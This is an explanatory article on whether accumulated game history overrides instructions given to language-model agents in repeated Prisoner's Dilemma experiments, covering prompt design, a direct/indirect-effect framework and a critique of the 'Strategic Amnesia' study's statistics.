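# Whether interaction history overrides early instructions to language-model agents in repeated games

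## Repeated games and how a language model is prompted to play them

In a repeated game, the same players face the same choice many times, and each can see what the others did before. Social scientists have used such games since the 1950s to study cooperation between people. In recent years, researchers have also had large language models play them. These models are programs that learn from huge amounts of text how to continue whatever text they receive, and one that plays a repeated game is called a language-model agent. Before play, the agent usually gets an instruction that tells it how to behave, for instance to be generous or to earn as many points as it can. During play, it can also see the interaction history, which is the record of earlier moves, payoffs and messages. Late in a long game, the history is much longer than the instruction, and how much the instruction still affects the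 agent's choices is an open question.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma and its strategies

Most of the experiments use the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players choose at the same moment, without talking, whether to cooperate or to defect. The usual payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0 points:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3 each | agent 0, partner 5 |
| **Agent defects** | agent 5, partner 0 | 1 each |

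Defecting earns more whatever the partner does: 5 points instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. If both players reason this way, they get 1 point each when they could have had 3. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the game goes back to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, who persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row in early 1950.

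Repeating the game changes the expected payoffs, because a partner can respond to a defection in later rounds. Suppose the game continues after each round with probability p, and the partner cooperates until the agent first defects, then defects in every later round. An agent that always cooperates can expect 3/(1 − p) points in total. One that always defects gets 5 points in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 5 + p/(1 − p). Always cooperating earns more whenever p is above one half. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, told their agents that another round would follow with a probability of 99%. At that probability, with the payoffs in the table, the expected total is 300 points for always cooperating and 104 for always defecting.

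None of this forces anyone to cooperate. Against a partner that always defects, the best reply is to defect as well, so an agent whose task is to earn points has to work out from the record what kind of partner it is facing. If both players know that a game will last ten rounds, they should both defect in the last one, because nobody can punish a defection afterwards. They then have nothing to lose by defecting in the ninth round, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Game theorists call this backward induction. People mostly do not play that way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their behaviour in long games of fixed length differs little from their behaviour in games of uncertain length, except in the final few rounds. Whether the length is known still matters for interpreting the experiments, since some prompts give the number of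 rounds and others give only the probability of another round.

A strategy is a rule that yields a move for every possible record. Always cooperate and always defect ignore the record altogether. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. Grim trigger cooperates until the partner defects once, and from then on it only defects. Here is how the four would play (C for cooperate, D for defect) against a partner that defects in round 1 and cooperates ever after:

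| Strategy | Rounds 1 to 5 | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | C C C C C | 12 |
| Always defect | D D D D D | 21 |
| Tit-for-tat | C D C C C | 14 |
| Grim trigger | C D D D D | 20 |

The defecting strategies do so well here only because this partner never retaliates. If the partner had cooperated from the start, three of the four rows would be identical, and an experimenter could not tell from the moves which of those three rules the agent was following.

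Some experiments instead use the public goods game. Each member of a group either keeps a sum of money or pays it into a pot, which the experimenter multiplies and divides equally among all members, including those who paid nothing. Each player earns more by keeping the money, but everyone earns more if all pay than if none do.

### From a game to a prompt

A language model keeps no memory of the game between moves, so the experimenters' program sends it a text with the rules, instructions and history each time it has to choose. The model writes a reply, and the program extracts the move, calculates the payoffs and adds the round to the history. The text often opens with a system prompt, a block that developers use for standing instructions. The whole text must fit into the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can take in at once.

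Experimenters can also show the model only the most recent rounds. The number of rounds shown is called the history window. Liu and colleagues varied it from 0 to 80 rounds in games of up to 500. Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024), in *Nicer Than Humans*, settled on a window of 10 rounds in games of 100.

Designs also differ in whether the agent writes anything besides its move. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) allowed the model a single token, roughly one short word, so it could not reason in writing. Fontana and colleagues asked for an action followed by a reason. Because a language model produces text from left to right, the reason could justify the move but not influence it. Liu and colleagues had their agents think through the rules and the history before deciding, so the reasoning could affect the choice.

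An invented prompt for round 1, with a history window of three rounds, might look like this:

> You are playing a game of many rounds with one partner. In each round you both choose A or B at the same time. If you both choose A, you get 3 points each. If you both choose B, you get 1 point each. If you choose differently, the one who chose B gets 5 points and the other gets 0. After every round there is a 99% chance of another. You are a generous player who cares about your partner's result as much as your own. This is round 1, so there is no record yet. Think it over in a few sentences, then end with A or B.

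By round 12 the first two paragraphs are unchanged and the third has become:

> This is the record of the last three rounds. In round 9, you chose A and your partner chose B; you got 0 points and your partner got 5. In round 10, you chose A and your partner chose B; you got 0 points and your partner got 5. In round 11, you both chose B and got 1 point each. This is round 12. Think it over in a few sentences, then end with A or B.

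The agent's window now shows its partner defecting three times in a row. It omits the first eight rounds, so the agent has no record of whether the partner cooperated in all of them.

Small choices of wording can also matter. The letters A and B stand in for "cooperate" and "defect" so that the model does not react to the words. Akata and colleagues used F and J for the same purpose, but Fontana and colleagues kept the plain words. They also asked their models about the rules and the history of play. Llama2, an open model from Meta, did badly on questions about running totals until the experimenters wrote the totals into the prompt.

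### Stated once or restated

There are two common ways to carry an instruction through such a game. In the first, the experimenters state it once at the start of a conversation, and each of the agent's replies and each result is added after it. In round 12 of the invented game, the model would read the sentence about generosity, then its eleven earlier replies, each followed by a result, and then the request for a move. If each reply contained eighty words of reasoning, nearly nine hundred words of the model's own prose would stand between the instruction and the choice. The program sends the whole conversation again at each move, so the instruction is still in the context, but it can be lost if the conversation outgrows the context window and the program cuts the oldest text.

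In the second set-up, the program builds a new prompt for every round and restates the instruction in it, as in the example above. Much of the published work on repeated games does this. Akata and colleagues combined the rules, the history so far and the question into a new prompt each time, and Fontana and colleagues kept the system prompt fixed while the record below it changed. Monoli, Sciangula and colleagues suggest in *Strategic Amnesia in LLM Agents playing the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma* that interactions may override initial prompts, but they too put the agent's assigned behavioural profile into every round's prompt.

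An instruction is literally "early" only if the experimenters state it once. A rebuilt prompt repeats the instruction each round alongside the record of play, so in round 12 the instruction is as recent as that record. A growing conversation normally preserves the reasoning that the agent wrote in earlier rounds, while a rebuilt prompt tends to keep only moves and payoffs unless the experimenters copy the reasoning back in.

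However, a model can stop following an instruction as the game record below it gets longer, even if every prompt restates the instruction. Fontana and colleagues had Llama2 play 100 rounds against a partner that always defected, and every prompt stated the aim of earning points. Defection is the only sensible choice against such a partner, and the model settled into it after about five to ten rounds. But when the prompt contained the full record, the model soon began cooperating again, and after round 50 it cooperated all the time, although it gained nothing by doing so. When the prompt showed only the last 10 rounds, it kept defecting to the end. The experimenters suspect that Llama2's general bias towards positive words combined with its difficulty in extracting useful information from a long prompt. The newer Llama3 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 played much the same with either history window,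 so the weakness appears specific to Llama2.

### Four kinds of instruction

Instructions also differ in how much of the agent's behaviour they specify. A goal specifies an outcome and leaves the moves to the agent. The system prompt of Fontana and colleagues told the player to "get the highest possible number of points in the long run", and Liu and colleagues asked for long-term cumulative reward. A persona assigns a character or disposition, such as benevolent, selfish or, in the invented prompt, generous. Fontana and colleagues avoided personas because, they argued, personas push a model towards predetermined behaviour and hide what it would do by itself. They cite six earlier studies that used personas.

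A strategy rule is the most restrictive instruction because it specifies a move for every possible record of play, such as "cooperate first, then do whatever your partner did last". A prohibition only rules something out. For example, an agent that sets prices in a simulated market might be told not to agree on prices with the other seller, but could otherwise charge what it likes.

In the earlier example, the agent is in round 12 and its partner has defected three times. Under a tit-for-tat rule, the agent must defect. If its goal is to earn points, defecting is probably right, though there is a case for trying to restore cooperation once more if the game is likely to last. If it was given a generous persona, the instruction doesn't specify whether it should forgive three defections or only two. A ban on fixing prices has no bearing on this choice.

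### Where the research began

Akata and colleagues published the first version of their study in 2023, covering GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They ran 1,224 games of ten rounds each, drawn from 144 kinds of two-player game, and then looked more closely at the Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 10, 8, 5 and 0. In their best-known result, a scripted partner defected in round 1 and cooperated from then on, but GPT-4 never cooperated with it again. This could reflect a grudge, or a grim trigger strategy, but a player trying to maximize points should also defect when the number of rounds is known and the partner never retaliates. When told beforehand exactly how the partner would behave, GPT-4 defected in every round.

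Telling GPT-4 in the prompt that the other player sometimes makes mistakes had the opposite effect, and the model returned to cooperation in round 3. This was information about the partner, not an instruction, but it shows that text outside the record of play changed the model's response to the same first defection. Akata and colleagues published a longer version in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025, which added Claude 2, Llama 2 and 195 human participants. They report that adding explicit end goals to the prompt did not stop the unforgiving play. People and GPT-4 cooperated with each other slightly more often when GPT-4 had first predicted the person's move.

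Fontana and colleagues objected in 2024 that games of this length were too short. Llama2 needed between five and ten rounds to settle into defection against a partner that always defected, so a ten-round experiment could end at about the time its behaviour settled. They therefore ran 100-round games, repeating each 100 times, against partners that cooperated at random with a set probability. Llama3 cooperated in fewer than 30% of rounds unless the partner always cooperated. Llama2 mostly defected against hostile partners and switched to cooperation once the partner cooperated in roughly 60 to 70% of rounds.

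All of these models are now several generations old, so their habits are a poor guide to those of current models, but researchers have kept using the method. The Decoder's *Researchers reveal that AI models have distinct strategic fingerprints* describes later tournaments between models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, run by researchers at King's College London and the University of Oxford. Each round's prompt again gave the full history and the payoffs, along with the probability that the game would end. Games have only slowly grown longer. Liu and colleagues, who ran games of up to 500 rounds, observed in 2026 that most earlier work had stopped at ten or fewer.

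## What counts as overriding an instruction, and how to test for it

If an agent cooperates early in a long game and defects late, a graph of cooperation by round cannot show which of three things is happening. The agent may be breaking its instruction, for example if it was told always to cooperate. The instruction may have stopped affecting its choices, so that it would now play the same way under a different instruction or none. Or the agent may still be following an instruction that calls for defection after what has happened in the game.

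### Three instructions against a constant defector

Take a game of 20 rounds with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, against a partner that always defects. Three agents follow their instructions perfectly:

| Instruction | Round 1 | Rounds 2 to 20 | Times cooperated | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | C | C | 20 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | C | D | 1 | 19 |
| Always defect | D | D | 0 | 20 |

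The tit-for-tat agent stops cooperating after round 1, and it obeys its instruction in every round. If the agent instructed to always cooperate had made the same moves, it would have broken its instruction 19 times.

Because the partner always defects, the tit-for-tat agent and the always-defect agent play identically from round 2 on. Their instructions still matter, because if the partner cooperated once, say in round 12, the tit-for-tat agent would cooperate in round 13 and the always-defect agent would not. A researcher who looked only at the identical rounds might wrongly conclude that the instructions no longer mattered.

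An agent can also break an instruction that still affects it. Suppose a model cooperates in 60% of late rounds when told always to cooperate, and in 20% with no instruction. The instructed model disobeys in 40% of late rounds, but the instruction still triples its cooperation rate. Conversely, a model told always to defect may obey perfectly against a constant defector only because it would have defected anyway.

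A history overrides an instruction if, with that history held fixed, including the instruction no longer changes the agent's choice as intended. The instruction must have changed the agent's choices earlier, and after this history it must still call for a different choice than the agent would make without it. Researchers can easily check what a strategy rule calls for, but with a persona they have to decide beforehand which moves count as out of character.

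### Direct and indirect effects

Call the two instructions I₁ and I₂. The gap between them at round t is the difference in the probability of cooperating (C) in that round:

> gap = P(C | I₁) − P(C | I₂)

Experimenters can estimate the gap by running many games under each instruction and comparing how many agents cooperate in round t. By then, however, the two groups of agents usually have different histories, and this affects their choices as well. Write h for a history up to round t, P(h | I₁) for the probability that a game under I₁ produces it, and P(C | I₁, h) for the probability that an agent with instruction I₁ cooperates after seeing it. The gap is then the sum of two parts:

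> direct effect = Σₕ P(h | I₁) × [P(C | I₁, h) − P(C | I₂, h)]

> indirect effect = Σₕ [P(h | I₁) − P(h | I₂)] × P(C | I₂, h)

The direct effect is the average difference between the model's choices under I₁ and under I₂ when it is shown the same histories, those that arise under I₁. The indirect effect is the difference between the model's choices after histories from I₁ and after histories from I₂, with the instruction kept at I₂. The term P(h | I₁) × P(C | I₂, h) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it drops out when the two effects are added.

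This way of splitting an effect comes from causal inference. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) illustrates it with a US court ruling on hiring discrimination. The court asked whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and everything else had been the same. A person's sex or race may also affect the employer's decision indirectly, through their qualifications, but such a case concerns only the direct effect. In a repeated game, the history takes the place of the qualifications, and whether it has overridden an instruction depends on the instruction's direct effect.

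This kind of direct effect is hard to measure in people. As Pearl explains, researchers would have to test the same people under both conditions, but someone who has had a treatment can no longer serve as an untreated subject. With a language model, an experimenter can send the same record with a different instruction as many times as needed.

### A lasting gap with no direct effect

Suppose two agents have instructions that differ only in the opening move. One must cooperate in round 1 and the other must defect, and both must play tit-for-tat from round 2 on. Each agent's partner plays grim trigger.

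| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Rounds 3 to 20 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that opens with cooperation | C | C | C | 60 |
| Its partner | C | C | C | 60 |
| Agent that opens with defection | D | C | D | 23 |
| Its partner | C | D | D | 23 |

In round 2, the second agent copies its partner's opening cooperation, but the partner has already begun to punish the agent. From round 3 on, the second agent and its partner both defect. The gap between the first and second agents is therefore 1 in round 1, 0 in round 2 and 1 in every later round.

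In round 1 there is no history, so the whole gap is a direct effect. From round 3 on, it is entirely an indirect effect. If an experimenter showed both agents the same record in round 20, both would copy the partner's last move and so make the same move. The instruction still determines how the second agent plays in round 20, but only because it led to a defection in round 1.

A direct effect of zero is evidence that the history overrode the instructions only if the instructions still call for different moves. Here, the instructions never called for different behaviour after round 1, so the history has not overridden anything.

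### A fixed-history test with five models

Experimenters can measure the direct effect with a fixed-history test, in which they give a model the same recorded history under different instructions, or different histories under one instruction. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, ran a test of this kind on a small scale. They told each model what it and its partner had done in the previous round and asked for its next move. There were four possible outcomes of that round, and a separate prompt asked for the opening move. Nine versions of the prompts contained a one-line instruction and a tenth contained none. The experimenters collected 50 answers for each combination. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from Anthropic, cooperated this many times under four of the ten versions:

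| Instruction | Opening move | After both cooperated | After only the partner defected | After only Claude defected | After both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| "Think about fair outcomes" | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| "Be a saint" | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| "Exploit the other agent as much as possible" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Claude plays the same way with the fairness instruction as it does with no instruction (the first row), so the instruction had no effect for history to override. Without that row, a reader could easily think that Claude considers fairness until its partner takes advantage of it. "Be a saint" changes Claude's choice only after the partner alone has defected, while the instruction to exploit the other agent changes it after every other type of history. An experimenter who tested only one type of history could therefore have concluded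 that one of these two instructions had no effect.

The same instruction can affect models differently. The line about fairness had no effect on Claude, but after mutual defection it raised the number of cooperative answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o from 0 out of 50 to all 50. "Be a saint" made Meta's Llama 3.3 less forgiving. After the partner alone had defected, Llama cooperated 13 times out of 50 with no instruction and never when told to be a saint.

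Ordinary play would have hidden most of this. When Pal and colleagues had the five models play each other without any of these instructions, in games described as lasting at least ten rounds, every model cooperated in every round. Yet the fixed-history answers show that GPT-4o would not have cooperated after either side defected, while Claude would have cooperated again unless only its partner had just defected.

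The experiment is a limited test of overriding. Every prompt restated the instruction and showed only one past round, so it is still unclear whether fifty rounds of play would have weakened the effect of "Be a saint". The experimenters also chose settings that make the models' answers nearly deterministic, so fifty identical answers show little more than that a model is consistent on one wording of the prompt.

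### Which histories to use

The formula for the direct effect uses the histories that arise under I₁. Using those that arise under I₂ would be equally valid but can give a very different result. For an example based on Claude's answers, suppose that Claude sees only the previous round and plays against a partner that always defects. If Claude is instructed to be a saint, it cooperates every round. With no instruction, it cooperates in round 1, then defects in round 2 because only its partner defected in round 1. In round 3 it cooperates again, because both players defected in round 2.

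So in round 3 both versions of Claude cooperate, and the gap is zero. If both get the saint's history, in which only the partner defected in round 2, the saint cooperates and the uninstructed Claude defects, so the direct effect is +1 and the indirect effect is −1. If both get the uninstructed Claude's history, both cooperate, and the two effects are zero. A researcher who measured only the gap, or used only the second history, would miss an effect of the largest possible size.

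No single mix of histories is correct. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (Didelez, Dawid and Geneletti, 2012) defines direct effects for any distribution of the intermediate variable, provided that the distribution stays the same when the treatment changes. In a repeated game, experimenters can therefore choose the mix of histories, but they should report it and preferably give results for each type of history separately.

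Histories from real games may also be too uniform to distinguish some strategies. Against a partner who always defects, tit-for-tat and always defect both defect from round 2 on, so the experimenter has to invent a history in which the partner has just cooperated to see the difference. Pearl gives a similar example of an effect that appears only under some conditions. A patient takes aspirin only when treated with a certain drug, and the drug works only with aspirin. The drug has no effect if aspirin intake is held at its untreated level of zero, but it does have one if the patient takes aspirin with or without treatment.

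Invented records also have a weakness. They may show the agent breaking its instruction, and a model might react to that inconsistency as well as to the moves, so it makes sense to use both kinds of record.

The recorded history should also contain everything the model would normally see, including its own earlier reasoning. If experimenters fix the moves but let each agent keep its own notes, an effect that works through the notes will look like a direct effect. The style of the earlier text can matter too. In a test of role-playing, *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026) compared two rewrites of the same conversations that kept the same facts and events. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked above Gemini 2.5 Pro after the well-written version and below it after a more generic and repetitive one.

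### A fuller design

Experimenters could test whether a long history overrides an instruction by first running games under three conditions, two with different instructions and one with none, and saving the records. They would then cut the records off at several points, such as before rounds 2, 10, 50 and 200, and show every shortened record to the model under all three conditions. With 20 records from each condition at each point and 10 answers per prompt, this would take 7,200 calls to the model. They would also add invented records on which the two instructions require different moves, and make the last few rounds identical in some short and long records, so that only the length and the older rounds differ.

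If history overrides the instruction, the direct effect should be large in the early rounds and shrink towards zero in the late ones, even on records where the instructions still call for different moves. The no-instruction condition would show whether the agents have returned to the model's default behaviour. If the direct effect remains large while cooperation in the original games falls, the instruction still influences the agent, and the fall comes from the histories it now faces. Comparing the agent's moves with what the instruction requires would show whether it is also obeying.

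Replaying a saved record tests only one decision at a time. In a real game, a changed move can change the partner's next move, and a small difference can grow or disappear. Experimenters therefore also need to restart games from the saved records with a different instruction and let them continue. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) used both replayed decisions and regenerated games to study messages between players.

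*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) used an intermediate design. It altered one of a model's past replies, then replayed the user's recorded messages while the model wrote new replies to them. In a repeated game, this would mean fixing the partner's moves and letting the agent's later moves change. Any difference that persisted would then have to come from the agent's side of the record, because the partner could not react.

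Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that anyone who blames an agent's behaviour on its history should run a comparison of this kind. Someone who only reads a finished transcript can't distinguish a cause from something that happened at the same time. They list four ways to change a history: repair its errors, attribute the same text to a different speaker, substitute neutral or idealized text of the same length, or insert an error. Liu and colleagues have already tried substitution in repeated games, replacing part of the visible record with invented rounds of cooperation.

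They also warn against changing the history without changing the situation to match. If an experimenter deletes a defection from the agent's record and continues the game, a grim trigger partner will keep punishing the agent unless the experimenter resets the partner too.

Restarted games also need a control in which nothing changes. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved the state of a simulated task at 24 points and continued from copies of it. The agent's tools sometimes failed at random in this task. The continuations matched one another, but they departed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when 5% of tool calls failed, and in 20 when 20% did. The saved state did not include the position of the random number generator. Once the experimenters restored that too, all 24 matched the original run. A restarted game could depart from the original in the same way if the agent's partner randomizes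 its moves.

A language model can answer the same prompt differently, so an instruction's apparent effect counts only if it is larger than this variation. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026), which replayed parts of a social-deduction game with altered wording, used a DeepSeek model whose answers can vary even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness. To measure this variation, the experimenters also ran two unaltered replays for each player and day.

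### What averages over rounds hide

A single cooperation rate for a whole game can be badly misleading about an instruction's influence. In the grim trigger example, the two agents cooperate in 100% and 5% of the 20 rounds. The 95-point difference makes it look as if the instruction had a strong influence throughout the game, although its direct effect ended after round 1. Against the constant defector, tit-for-tat and always defect have cooperation rates of 5% and 0%, which makes the two rules look nearly the same.

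Averages also don't show the order of moves. In the Prisoner's Dilemma games of Lorè and colleagues, the small model Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated about 44% of the time when the players could not exchange messages, and 80% of the agents switched their move after every round. From the average alone, this regular switching could be mistaken for indecision.

The same problem affects studies of personas. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, told agents either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish" and had them play ten rounds against another copy of the same model at each of ten payoff scales. At the eight larger scales, GPT-5.4 Nano cooperated only about 2 percentage points more often with the cooperative persona than with the selfish one, a difference that could be due to chance. The persona may have had no effect, an effect that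 faded after the early rounds, or opposite effects in different rounds that cancelled out.

Qwen3 235B cooperated 68 points more often when given the selfish persona, the opposite of what the instruction should produce. The average does not show whether history contributed to this reversal. If the difference was already reversed in round 1, when there was no history, the cause must be how the model interpreted the prompt.

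## The Strategic Amnesia experiment and its claim about initial prompts

In the abstract of their 2026 paper, Monoli and colleagues write that interactions "may eventually override initial alignment prompts". According to the abstract, they tested agents with and without behavioural instructions, and the instructions affected early play but mattered less as the game went on. The experiment in the body of the paper instead tests what happens to cooperation when the experimenters remove part of an agent's record late in the game. Its results provide some evidence about how models respond to a hostile partner, but none of them compare agents with different instructions.

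Bertolotti, one of the five authors, lists the paper in *Scientific publications* as under review for the workshop From Objects to Agents. The workshop met in Salerno in June 2026, according to WOA 2026's *Program* (2026).

### Design

The experimenters used two models from OpenAI (GPT-4o mini and o4-mini) and two from Google (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and a preview of Gemini 3 Flash). Each model played the Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs against a scripted partner that always defected. Each game had 20 rounds, numbered 0 to 19.

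The experiment varied two settings, memory and reflection. The prompt included the record of earlier rounds only when memory was on. When reflection was on, the agent also wrote a reflection note, a short explanation of its play that it saw again in later rounds. Testing four models under every pairing of these settings gave 16 combinations, and the experimenters ran each one three times, for 48 runs.

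Every run included four versions of the game, which differed only in how the program treated the record from round 14 on. In the control arm, it left the record unchanged. In the second arm, it removed the partner's defections. In the third, it showed only the last three rounds, and in the fourth, only the last seven. That gives 48 × 4 × 20 = 3,840 moves.

If an agent defects because it can see that its partner defects, then the wipe, which hides those defections, should bring cooperation back. Monoli and colleagues report that it never did. They conclude that by round 14 the agents had settled into a pattern of defection that no longer depended on the evidence that had produced it.

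### The first defection

In round 0, every agent with memory cooperated. In round 1, after seeing a single defection, agents with memory cooperated in one of 24 games (4%) in the control arm and in none of 24 in the arm that would later lose its record of defections. From round 1 to round 13, their average cooperation rate was between 4% and 17%, depending on the arm. Agents without memory cooperated at rates between 25% and 42% over the whole game, with no trend.

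This is the clearest result in the paper. The round number changed for both groups, but only the agents that could see the record changed their play. Three runs per combination are enough to detect a fall of this size.

An agent following a tit-for-tat rule or a goal of earning points would also have switched to defection, so the collapse of cooperation alone does not show whether the agents broke an instruction, were no longer influenced by it, or still followed it.

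The difference in cooperation rates between the two memory settings is harder to interpret. In round 0 there was no history, yet every agent with memory cooperated, while the reported rate for agents without memory never rose above 42%. History can't explain the difference because the gap existed before the first move. The most likely cause is a difference in wording between the two prompts, but the paper does not print them.

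Wording can have effects that large. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs throughout. They gave agents one persona, a strategic player who wants to maximize its payoff, written as plain prose, a bulleted list or a table. Changing only the format moved GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by up to 76 percentage points, while the same change moved another model's rate by only 1 point.

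Monoli and colleagues nevertheless treat play without memory as the models' natural level of cooperation, which they put at roughly 34 to 50%. The upper figure comes from agents with neither memory nor notes, which cooperated in exactly 50% of rounds both before and after round 14. After round 14, Gemini 3 Flash never cooperated in any setting, and o4-mini cooperated only 17 times across all settings. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite must therefore have made at least 127 of this group's 144 cooperative moves, and they had 144 chances to cooperate between them. Two models cooperated nearly always and the other two hardly ever, so the 50% average could arise without any model having a natural level near 50%.

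### What the wipe changed

Cooperation fell after round 14 in all four arms, including the control arm, where the experimenters removed nothing. The last column subtracts the control arm's decline from each of the others:

| Record from round 14 | Rounds 0 to 13 | Rounds 14 to 19 | Change (points) | Difference from control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged (control) | 25.2% | 19.8% | −5.36 | – |
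| Partner's defections removed | 26.9% | 21.9% | −5.06 | +0.30 |
| Last three rounds only | 24.9% | 20.5% | −4.37 | +0.99 |
| Last seven rounds only | 25.5% | 18.4% | −7.04 | −1.68 |

Almost no difference remains after the subtraction. The percentages from round 14 on correspond to 57, 63, 59 and 53 cooperative moves out of 288 in each arm, so the most and least cooperative arms are ten moves apart. Before round 14, when the arms were still treated identically, they differed by up to 2.1 percentage points, which is more than any of the differences in the last column.

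Monoli and colleagues describe the last row, the seven-round window, as the most aggressive erasure and the sharpest drop. But a seven-round window preserves more of the record than a three-round window, and the three-round arm had the smallest decline of all. If forgetting caused the decline, the three-round arm should have declined more than the seven-round arm.

Splitting the same changes by memory setting gives a sense of how much of this is chance:

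| Change after round 14 (points) | Control | Defections removed | Last three rounds | Last seven rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory on | −10.02 | −4.17 | −7.04 | −9.23 |
| Memory off | −0.69 | −5.95 | −1.69 | −4.86 |

The agents in the bottom row had no record, so the program had nothing to remove or shorten. They serve as a placebo group, so all four of their figures should be about the same, but cooperation fell by 5.95 points in the arm that "lost" its defections and by 0.69 in the control arm. Monoli and colleagues call the declines without memory marginal, and in their discussion they quote the other three figures but leave out the −5.95.

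With memory on, cooperation fell 5.85 points less when the defections were wiped than it did in the control arm. This difference could be noise, since the same comparison without memory gives a difference of 5.26 points in the opposite direction, which can only be noise. An experiment this noisy could not detect a real effect of five points, so it does not establish that the wipe led to the partial recovery the experimenters hoped to see, or that the wipe had no effect.

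The paper contains no confidence intervals or significance tests. Monoli and colleagues argue that the overall decline of 5.46 points cannot be chance because they had so many observations. However, the 3,840 moves are not independent, since an agent that defects in one round usually defects in the next, so the effective sample size is closer to the 48 runs. Ye and colleagues counted each run, not each move, as one observation and ran each condition 30 times, while Monoli and colleagues ran each combination only three times.

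### Why cooperation fell even in the control arm

Most of the decline in cooperation among agents with memory comes from the opening move, when all of them cooperated. The experimenters first define the effect of the wipe as the change between round 13 and round 15, the rounds on either side of it. But their tables compare the average of rounds 0 to 13 with the average of rounds 14 to 19, so the first average includes the opening move.

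In that comparison, cooperation among agents with memory falls from 16.8% to 9.2%. Excluding round 0 lowers the earlier figure to 10.4% and shrinks the fall from 7.6 points to 1.2. These agents had stopped cooperating thirteen rounds before the wipe, so it could not reduce their cooperation much further.

Gemini 3 Flash is the extreme case. Its cooperation rate fell from 4.3% to zero, which Monoli and colleagues describe as a complete and irreversible lock into defection. The 4.3% amounts to 29 cooperative moves, 24 of which were opening moves by agents with memory. In effect, the model cooperated once per game when it had a memory and otherwise defected, with five exceptions.

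### A wipe that left the partner defecting

Even with hundreds of runs, two of the three treatments could hardly have restored cooperation. The partner had defected in every round, so an agent shown only the last three or seven rounds still saw its partner defect every time. An agent that wanted to earn points, or that was copying its partner's last move, had the same reason to defect as before. Monoli and colleagues acknowledge that shortening the window doesn't change which moves the agent sees.

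Removing the defections was a better test, but possibly a very short one. The partner kept defecting after round 14, and Monoli and colleagues describe the record as "briefly cleared", which suggests that new defections stayed in it. If so, the agents saw a new defection from round 15 on, and a single defection in round 1 had been enough to end cooperation almost everywhere. Only one of the six rounds in the later average would then have tested the effect of an empty record. Replacing the defections with invented cooperation would have given the agents a positive reason to change course, which an empty record does not.

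If the record of the partner's moves really was blank in round 14, these agents were in much the same position as in round 0, when they all cooperated, yet Monoli and colleagues report no return to cooperation. This may be because the agents could still see their own earlier defections and any notes they had written. The higher round number could also have played a part, since a prompt for round 14 with no history is unusual.

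### Retaliation rates

Monoli and colleagues also report that agents retaliated against 91.7% of the defections they observed before round 14 and 92.9% afterwards. These figures come from 650 cases that followed cooperation and 1,846 that followed defection. This partner never cooperated, so the cases must have been sorted by the agent's own previous move. The 91.7% therefore measures how often agents that had just defected did so again, not how often they retaliated.

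All 2,496 cases followed a defection by the partner. Across these cases, agents defected in about 78% of rounds before the wipe and 80% after it. Half of the cases come from agents without memory, which had no record of the partner's moves to retaliate against.

Agents that had just cooperated did so again 59.9% of the time before round 14 and 71.4% afterwards. Monoli and colleagues take this to mean that the wipe polarized the agents and made the few cooperators more committed. But the increase may simply reflect the opening round. In 96 games with memory, the agent cooperated in round 0, and nearly all of these agents then defected. The paper gives round-1 figures for only two of the arms, but if cooperation fell as steeply in the other two, leaving out the step from round 0 to round 1 raises the 59.9% figure to about 70%.

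### Reflection notes

Monoli and colleagues consider the effect of the reflection notes their most important finding. Cooperation fell by 8.26 points after round 14 among agents that wrote notes and by 2.65 points among agents that did not. The fall was larger with notes in all four arms and for all four models. The difference ranged from 1.5 points for Gemini 3 Flash to 9.3 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

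The researchers' explanation is that an agent writes down a justification for defecting, reads it in the next round and is persuaded by it. The wipe removes the evidence but not the justification. They compare this to confirmation bias in people.

| Change after round 14 (points) | With notes | Without notes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | −7.84 | −2.88 | 4.96 |
| Defections removed | −9.33 | −0.79 | 8.54 |
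| Last three rounds only | −5.56 | −3.17 | 2.39 |
| Last seven rounds only | −10.32 | −3.77 | 6.55 |

(The paper's text attributes the −10.32 to the three-round arm, but the underlying counts match the seven-round arm.)

If the notes prevented agents from recovering after a wipe, the difference should be much larger in the three treated arms than in the control arm, which had no wipe. It averages 5.83 points in the treated arms and 4.96 in the control arm. Most of the difference therefore occurs without a wipe, and the notes seem to be associated with a general decline in cooperation over the game.

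The published averages also allow a split by memory setting, which the paper does not report:

| Change after round 14 (points) | With notes | Without notes |
|---|---|---|
| Memory on | −9.9 | −5.3 |
| Memory off | −6.6 | 0.0 |

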